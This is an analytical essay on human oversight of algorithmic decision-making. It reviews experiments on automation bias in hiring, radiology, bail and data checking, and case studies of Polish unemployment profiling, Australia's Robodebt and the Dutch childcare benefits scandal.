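In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the applicants. Each of them added up numbers for five minutes, then received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would do well. The "fair" version considered age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also considered gender and nationality,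 and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair software, and 477 had advice from the generic software. All of them earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. The researchers warned the people with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

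Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic software as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the software clearly preferred one applicant, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always agreeing with it.

This disagreement did not remove the bias. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair software and turned into a preference for men with the generic software. The generic software also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair software did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as strongly with software as without it.

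To counteract a bias against women, reviewers would have to reject recommendations that disadvantage women at a higher rate than other recommendations. An employer could easily mistake these results for strong oversight, since its reviewers would be rejecting almost half of all recommendations. Selective rejection is difficult when reviewers judge one pair of applicants at a time, because there is usually a respectable reason to prefer either one. The bias is much easier to see by counting how many women the firm hired over a year. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own commentary on the study, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and also calls for technical, organisational and policy measures.

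The experiment's design may have made people more likely to follow the generic software. It was more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 92% against 85%, so people who earned more for picking good performers had a reason to use it. Real employers may create a similar pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The professionals also saw only six facts about each applicant. A manager who meets the applicants has more information, but also more opportunity to favour people like herself.

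### Changing the wrong recommendations

A large numerical error should be easier to notice than a bias. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students at a technical university. Participants predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 108 chosen at random had to accept the recommendation, while the other 184 could change it.

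Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, and made the predictions slightly worse. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendation. Participants changed 60% of the recommendations that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the more accurate ones. They also made smaller changes to the bad recommendations, 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

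The participants intervened constantly instead of rubber-stamping the recommendations, but they had almost no ability to tell which ones contained large errors. This is unsurprising, because they had the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback. If the model was wrong about a student, they would usually have been wrong too. The result therefore applies best to reviewers who have only the information the software has, and even for them the average loss of accuracy was small.

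Having the power to intervene made people seven percentage points more likely to choose the model over a human adviser, and more confident in their predictions. An organisation might therefore win acceptance for its software by adding human reviewers, even if those reviewers make the results worse.

### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Experts who can examine the evidence themselves also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category on the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

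| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right after a wrong suggestion, though this figure is imprecise because there were only five of them. The gap between their results after right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm, because right suggestions presumably improved their results. Somebody who would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone could score 80% after right suggestions and 20% after wrong ones, a gap of 60 points, although the wrong suggestions lowered the score by only 40. Wrong suggestions would probably be rarer in normal screening and so cause fewer mistakes in total, though radiologists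 might also be less alert to them.

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, suggests showing doctors how confident the software is and teaching them how it reasons. An American experiment gives some reason to doubt that simple explanations would be enough. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. For some physicians, the tool drew boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported its advice. For the others, it showed a typical X-ray of the disease it had diagnosed.

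When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes marking where to look on the X-ray reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown the typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with the boxes and 26.1% with the typical X-ray, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right, and can make a wrong diagnosis seem well founded.

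The tool also displayed a confidence level between 65% and 94%, which had no detectable effect on how useful the physicians found the advice. But the researchers had picked the number at random, so the experiment couldn't test whether a confidence level that was lower when the tool was likely to be wrong would have helped.

### Errors that are hard to catch

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each figure appeared next to the table it came from. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise.

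The duplicated month in the housing case may be of this harder kind. Both wage reports were genuine, so an official who compared the software's figures with the reports would find they matched. To catch the duplication, the official would also have to realise that two employers had reported the same wages.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer needless changes, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same as the other half's. A benefits agency that requires a written report after every override should probably expect fewer overrides, both needed and needless. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because trying harder could not make up for not understanding the rules.

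Participants who had expressed more negative attitudes to AI in an earlier survey were more accurate than enthusiasts. They rejected more correct figures but missed fewer errors. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have had some other quality that helped them. The result also does not mean that an agency could improve its staff's work by telling them to distrust the software.

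### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions provide evidence about reviewers whose choices, unlike those of people in an experiment, have real consequences. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

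As with refused loans, the selective labels problem makes it hard to tell whether those overrides were right. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases show how such people behave after release. The researchers could then estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge, starting with those it scored as least risky. Because the shares are equal, the comparison tests how well a judge chooses whom to release, regardless of how strict or lenient she is.

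On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, so about 24 more of every 1,000 released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data, so an auditor could not have identified them by their override rates. They were no more experienced, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone was arrested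 for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

Both groups of judges received the same kind of written report, and generally made up their minds before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The difference seems to be which facts they used. The weaker judges, for instance, gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which did not predict misconduct well. Giving reviewers more information can therefore make their decisions worse if they cannot tell which parts matter.

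Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain defendants. This public pressure hardly changed misconduct by defendants, and the judges soon returned to their earlier habits.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

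The first randomised field trial of such advice took place in bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a well-known American risk score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, gives the sample as 1,891. When judges had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without it.

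Judges can agree with most of the software's advice even if it changes very little, because they might have made most of the same decisions anyway. The 70% figure alone could therefore mislead readers about how much the software influenced the court.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, found that replacing the judge with either the score or a large language model would have led to worse decisions about cash bail. The score tended to be too harsh, recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble without it.

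This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. Part of the explanation may be that the two analyses measured different things. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants but kept each judge's own release rate, so their comparison could not penalize the algorithm for too strict a threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the recommendations as the judge received them, threshold included. A score can rank people well and still lead to harsh recommendations for too many of them. In the housing case, the official might be worse than the software at ranking claims by risk, yet right to think that 70 is too low a threshold for refusing rent.

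The two places also used different scores, and neither result necessarily applies to a third place. *Triage Score* (2026) studies the question using a newer trial in Utah, where researchers can see all the information judges had when they decided. This should make it easier to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone.

### Following advice for some people and not others

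Recommendations can change decisions even when they contain no new prediction. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations based on risk scores in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*. Albright's results suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge can presumably say she followed official advice.

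*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that the judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities in release. In Virginia, by contrast, judges departed from a sentencing tool to give young people shorter sentences than it would have produced.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow advice more readily when it matches stereotypes about a group, a tendency they call "selective adherence." In an experiment with 904 participants, people did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.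 The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of the danger. If so, selective adherence may depend partly on what officials have recently learned, and could return as memory of the scandal fades.

Neither group trusted algorithms more than human experts, and an earlier experiment with 605 people had the same result. Some apparently excessive trust in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

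### Two scores for the same applicant

Admissions officers at a selective American university seem to have relied less on the particular score they saw. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's chances depended on that score. They could not ethically give real applicants scores they knew to be inferior, so they built two similarly accurate models from slightly different historical data. The models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

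Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the large sample suggests. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants about whom the models disagreed, and the margin of error allows for an increase of roughly one percentage point in that rate, which would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The scores were also only one or two points apart in about 70% of the disagreements. Because the officers saw a score for every applicant, the experiment could not measure the effect of introducing scores.

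The officers' working arrangements may have protected the applicants. The officers had recommendation letters that the models had not used, and the university set no score for automatic rejection. The housing official works under very different conditions and sees a score of 87 in red, above a threshold of 70.

### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence for the housing case comes from child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Some scores were wrong because the software had miscalculated information about families' past contact with child welfare services. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though, according to Lee and colleagues' summary, some overrides required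 a supervisor's approval.

The workers could still see the correct history in their data system and had the authority to contradict the software. The error was in the software's inputs, like the duplicated month, so somebody who knew the family's real record could see that the score did not fit. These were also real reports about children, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider important because people may behave differently with invented calls.

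The fault was an accident, not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the cases may have affected the result. The workers also reduced the effects of the wrong scores but did not eliminate them. Still, the study is good evidence that officials do not always accept whatever a computer produces. Lee and colleagues also describe research on a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Workers who used their own judgment reduced the gap to 9%.

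Officials in Catalonia, who use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, appear much more compliant. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it predicts will reoffend do so. The officials may still be right to agree, because a prisoner can pose a serious risk and not reoffend. But the procedure encourages agreement. Officials see the system's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording an independent judgment. The researchers suspect that the assessment acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little.

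### Combining the studies

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference from the better one was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. It typically fell short on tasks in which people made decisions, while results were more promising for creating things, such as text.

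The pattern fits the break-even rule for review, but an average over many tasks is not enough to decide whether a particular agency should keep its reviewers. The experiments mostly measured task performance, and officials may have other duties, such as listening to claimants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's newer review of criminal justice reaches a different conclusion about over-reliance. They find that risk scores have at most a modest effect on judges' decisions, and no good evidence that judges use them as a shortcut. In Virginia, judges paid less attention to the scores over time. In one laboratory experiment the review describes, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. The review covers mostly American courts, and they did not attempt an exhaustive search. Still, judges and radiologists need different kinds of help. Training that makes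 people more suspicious of software might benefit an inexperienced radiologist, but it could worsen the decisions of a judge who already overrides it too freely.

### What separates good review from bad

Independent evidence seems especially important. The call workers had correct records to check the score against, whereas the Swiss participants had no information that the model lacked. However, the radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. Perhaps the conflict between a correct record and a wrong one is fairly easy to see, while an image needs interpretation, and a suggestion can influence what the reader thinks she sees. If so, the housing official has the easier task, provided he opens the payslips and knows what to look for.

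Reviewers might judge images and other unclear evidence better if they recorded their own judgment before seeing the software's output, because they would then have a view to compare with the suggestion. This would take longer, and they might still abandon a correct first answer.

Reviewers also differ so much in skill that one rule for all of them may work badly. Most judges in the bail court would keep making the results worse if nothing changed, but abolishing overrides would also block the good ones its best judges make. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the weaker judges to focus on the facts that the better ones use. A benefits agency could go further and let officials with good results in blind rechecks override scores on their own, while asking the others to get a second opinion.

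The effort of overriding also matters, but perhaps less when the evidence is clear. Online workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a replacement, yet the call workers contradicted wrong scores even when that meant going to a supervisor. These people differed in training, motivation and much else, so comparing them can only suggest this explanation. A much better test would be an experiment in which only some officials saw the payslips on the same screen and only some had to justify an override.

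### From risk scores to current models

Much of this evidence comes from software far simpler than the AI systems of 2026. The Public Safety Assessment combines nine factors using whole-number weights, and the doctors in both imaging experiments worked with simulated AI. Ben-Michael and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model did worse than a judge, but that result is a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

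Better models may make useful review harder. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people add less when the AI is better at the task than they are. Reviewers may also have less information that the AI lacks. An older program might compare only payroll totals, but a language model could read the payslips and the notes of a telephone call. It would still have no information about the takeover in March if nobody had asked the cleaner.

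Language models can also explain their reasoning, which could make their mistakes easier to find or more convincing. In an experiment with radiologists, step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI help, and by 7.2% compared with an answer without an explanation. A list of possible diagnoses was less useful. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on the experiment, adds that the list made doctors more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors commonly work with such lists. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped more than the boxes on the chest X-rays because a reader can check each step. But in a benefits office, a fluent explanation of why the cleaner's income doubled in March could be wrong only in its first step, which treats two wage reports as two wages.

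## Why officials let wrong automated decisions stand

Officials in public agencies sometimes recognise an error and let it stand, whereas reviewers in experiments mostly fail because they cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) observes in *How Context Matters* that research on over-reliance has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the context in which officials work. That context includes policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

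To correct a wrong decision, an official has to notice the error, have the authority to change the result, find the time, and not suffer for doing it. These practical requirements overlap with the four conditions for oversight, but they make it easier to see where an agency went wrong. The obstacles differed in Poland, Australia and the Netherlands, and some of the worst harm came from rules that no reviewer could have fixed.

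### Three profiles for Polish job seekers

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software used a formula to calculate a score from 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age, sex and disability, were already in the records, and an adviser collected the other 16 in an interview.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 2–5% of the unemployed were in the first profile, for well-qualified people who would probably find work quickly. About two thirds were in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. The remaining 30% or so were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In theory they could join special programmes, but job centres rarely had any.

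Advisers could change a profile but rarely did. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a ministry figure from 2015 showing that 0.58% of profiles were changed. Roughly half of the advisers had never changed one. Later counts were higher but stayed below 4%.

The interviews make it hard to believe that so few profiles were wrong. In December 2014 an interview lasted 5.2 minutes on average, which left about 20 seconds for each question. The adviser had to fit each answer into a fixed list that the job seeker could not see. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One adviser said she sometimes entered "too much competition" for a homeless person, knowing that this was wrong.

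Advisers had little time to review profiles. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser, and anyone who changed a profile had to write a justification. The software also displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS also reports that advisers had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

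Moving somebody up from the third profile also created work for advisers. Advisers at one job centre met people in the second profile as often as once a week, and those in the third as rarely as twice a year. Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. An adviser who moved a difficult case out of the third profile could therefore expect more appointments and perhaps worse results. Advisers often knew enough to object to a profile, and most had the authority, but they lacked the time and, from their own point of view, had no good reason to do so.

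More careful review by advisers would have solved only part of the problem. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that a planned share of people, at first 60%, would fall into the second profile. An adviser could move one person up but could not create more training places. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the scoring assessed women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the system lacked a proper legal basis because parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data it used.

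### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find people who had claimed too much in benefits by under-reporting their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared this average with the wages she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the software inferred that she had hidden income.

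A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Even if she had truthfully reported earning nothing while unemployed, the software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. Income averaging works only for people with steady wages. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme, points out that it suited students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

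The department then asked the woman to prove the inference wrong and demanded the money if she could not. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in late 2016 might have needed six-year-old payslips, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. An agency that wants money back normally has to show that the person owes it. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to people who were much less able to meet it than the department.

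Accounts of the staff's role in Robodebt differ. The EDPS describes employees who were formally responsible for checking debt notices but processed many without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. The Commission had the documents and the witnesses, so its account is more reliable for that phase. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of careless reviewers, because the department had removed the reviewers for those notices.

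Staff who dealt with the consequences noticed the error. In a submission reprinted by Riotact (2023), a former employee wrote that colleagues recognised "from day one" that averaging misrepresented people's earnings. When they raised it at staff meetings, managers told them in very strong terms to stop. Another worker told the Royal Commission that his office ranked compliance officers on a spreadsheet by the calls they made and the debts they raised. Managers also had targets. *Top staff resistant to Robodebt overhaul* (The New Daily, 2022) reports testimony from Karen Harfield, a former general manager at the department, that senior staff resisted changing the scheme because the government's budget required a large number of interventions.

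Training these employees to recognise automation bias would have achieved very little. They already distrusted the output, but they had no authority over the method and risked their standing by criticising it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. An official who only checked that the software had divided by 26 correctly would therefore have approved an unlawful debt. Officials could have got one person's debt right by phoning the employer for the real wages, but that would have meant abandoning the method the scheme was built on.

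Lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before ministers approved the scheme. Several years of outside checks failed to stop it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The national Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation.

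The scheme had 433,000 victims, according to a minister quoted in The New Daily (2023). The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Dutch childcare benefits

Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefit in advance and had to be able to prove later that they were entitled to it. From 2013, the tax authority used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

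Amnesty International, which examined the model in 2021, reported that the officials were not told why a parent had a high score. They could inspect her childcare contract and bank statements, but they could not judge whether the original suspicion was reasonable or came partly from her foreign passport. An official who starts with an unexplained warning may also search until they find some minor fault. The difficult step in this case was noticing the error, because the benefits office hid the evidence of it from the reviewers.

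Not every case came from the model. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used them. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, criticised this approach for ignoring individual circumstances.

The greatest damage came after a check, because officials and judges read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 and had to pay €2,000 of the childcare costs herself could have to return the whole €10,000 if she could prove that she had paid only €1,500. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019. Before then, an official who concluded that a parent was honest and had made a small mistake might still demand everything back, and more time or a better screen would not have helped him.

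The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families or on low incomes. They often owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the office, wrote in a memo that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. According to Amnesty, the office had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to keep going.

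| | Poland | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | Often possible | Staff noticed early | Hard, because officials did not know why the model flagged a parent |
| Authority to act | Yes on paper, but some managers forbade changes | No review before notices went out in the online phase; staff could not change the method | Little, because the accepted reading of the law required full repayment |
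| Time | A few minutes per interview | Less important than the missing review | Less important than the law |
| Reward for acting | Extra work and possible trouble with supervisors | Managers valued the number of debts | The office needed to recover money |
| What no reviewer could mend | Planned shares and an inadequate legal basis | Unlawful averaging | The all-or-nothing rule |

### The moral crumple zone

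When an automated system does harm, people often blame the person whose job was to watch it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here a person with limited control over the system takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they did not understand. Many accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' mistakes. Elish, whom the EDPS quotes on this point, argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute, and that designing such a role for them makes them perform worse.

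The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, ended in a similar way. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been watching television, so she was not blameless. The idea of a crumple zone still applies, because it draws attention to the decisions of the people who gave one person a monotonous job and relied on her never to look away.

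The housing official from the earlier example is in much the same position. If a newspaper reported the cleaner's case, the agency could announce that an employee had failed to check the payslips and would get more training. The software would still count wages twice. A review that catches no errors can therefore still be useful to an agency, because it lets the agency attribute the refusal to a particular employee.

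The three scandals fit this account only in part. The New Daily (2024) reports that an official inquiry into conduct in Australia found that some senior staff had delegated unsustainable amounts of work to their juniors and then deflected accountability. But the investigations eventually focused on those senior staff, and in the Netherlands the whole government resigned in January 2021. In both countries, the claimants suffered most, and Elish's metaphor leaves them out.

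Fear of blame also affects officials before anything has gone wrong. A Polish adviser who changed a profile left a record and a written reason, so if the change later looked like a mistake, it was clearly the adviser's own. Accepting a profile left nothing unusual in the system, and the adviser could blame the software if the profile was wrong. Accepting was therefore safer, even for an adviser who disagreed with the software. An agency could reduce this imbalance by asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted outputs too, so that agreeing also requires some thought.

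### Whether officials should have more discretion

Governments often buy automated decision software because they distrust how officials use their discretion. This complicates the obvious remedy of giving officials more freedom to depart from the software. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that supporters of the Polish system presented it as a cure for "creaming", in which job centres give the best help to people who would probably find work anyway.

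Their concern was justified. One Polish manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he wanted his staff to "pick raisins", meaning choose the clients most likely to succeed. Some advisers assumed people in the third profile had registered only for free health insurance. Others made sure a homeless person ended up in that profile whatever the score. Evidence from Kentucky's bail courts also suggests that people with the power to override can use it to help some groups more than others.

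The software did not solve this problem, because advisers still decided how to phrase a question, whether to ask it, and which answer to tick. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some advisers treated the computer's answer as final, some used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the client wanted. The ministry's log recorded open disagreements, but it could not show when an adviser had chosen different answers to get the desired profile. The controls therefore discouraged advisers from openly overriding the profile, which an auditor could examine, but did little to prevent these hidden adjustments.

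*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) looks at how officials ration their discretion. It treats overrides as a limited budget, because housing places are scarce and supervisors tolerate only so many exceptions. For example, a caseworker might have one override left and two days to use it. Each day there is a 50% chance that an override would help, and when it would, the average benefit is 10 points. Saving the override for tomorrow is therefore worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it today only if the benefit exceeds 5 points.

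With more days and more overrides, the threshold changes as both run down, but the logic stays the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove that doubling every benefit would not change how often an ideal caseworker overrides, which depends on how the benefits are distributed. It is better to wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, such as getting a family away from immediate danger, and to use overrides early if the gains are all fairly similar.

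Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers' overrides favoured a type of housing more often when places in it had recently become free. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers warn that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern, so the data do not prove that caseworkers think in terms of a budget. Even so, two families with the same needs may get different answers because one came on a Friday, which is unfair even if no caseworker is prejudiced.

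The model suits decisions about who should get something scarce. It suits the cleaner's case much less well, because correcting her wages doesn't take a flat away from anyone else. If an agency treats both kinds of override alike and disapproves of officials who make many, those officials may save overrides for dramatic cases and leave errors like a duplicated month uncorrected.

Factual corrections should therefore be easy and unlimited. An official with a payslip in front of him should be able to replace a wrong figure without asking permission. Overrides that put one person ahead of another should have more controls, such as written reasons and regular comparisons of who benefits. The distinction is not always clear, since an adviser's view of somebody's "motivation" can look like a fact once it is in a database. But treating the two differently addresses the complaint about favouritism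 without forcing officials to approve figures they know are wrong.

More discretion also costs money. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that caseworkers who were already short of time had to do extra work to repair procedures and decisions that algorithms had disrupted. It also describes a simple tool, designed around the caseworkers' own judgment, that led to better outcomes, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. An agency that introduces software mainly to save on staff is unlikely to make that investment.

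### Reforms and compensation up to 2026

Poland abolished its profiling system in 2019. By then, a government evaluation had found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought it should change.

Australia stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. The next year it cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and settled a class action for A$1.8 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

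The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address why staff could not get the error corrected. It recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline employees when designing new programmes, respond to their feedback, and have senior managers spend time in frontline roles. It also called for a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, and for publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, but on automated decisions it promised only to consider a new legal framework and an auditing body.

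Findings about personal responsibility took longer. In 2024 the conduct inquiry found that two former department heads had breached the public service code. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. It made no new recommendations, because the government had already changed its budget procedures and the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

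The Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. Officials can now depart from a rule that would have an unreasonable result, which their predecessors had no authority to do. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Parents recognised as victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them, and many were still waiting for a settlement of losses above that amount. To decide those claims, officials have to assess each family's circumstances, which the benefits office had failed to do when it demanded repayment.

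## Oversight by institutions and by citizens

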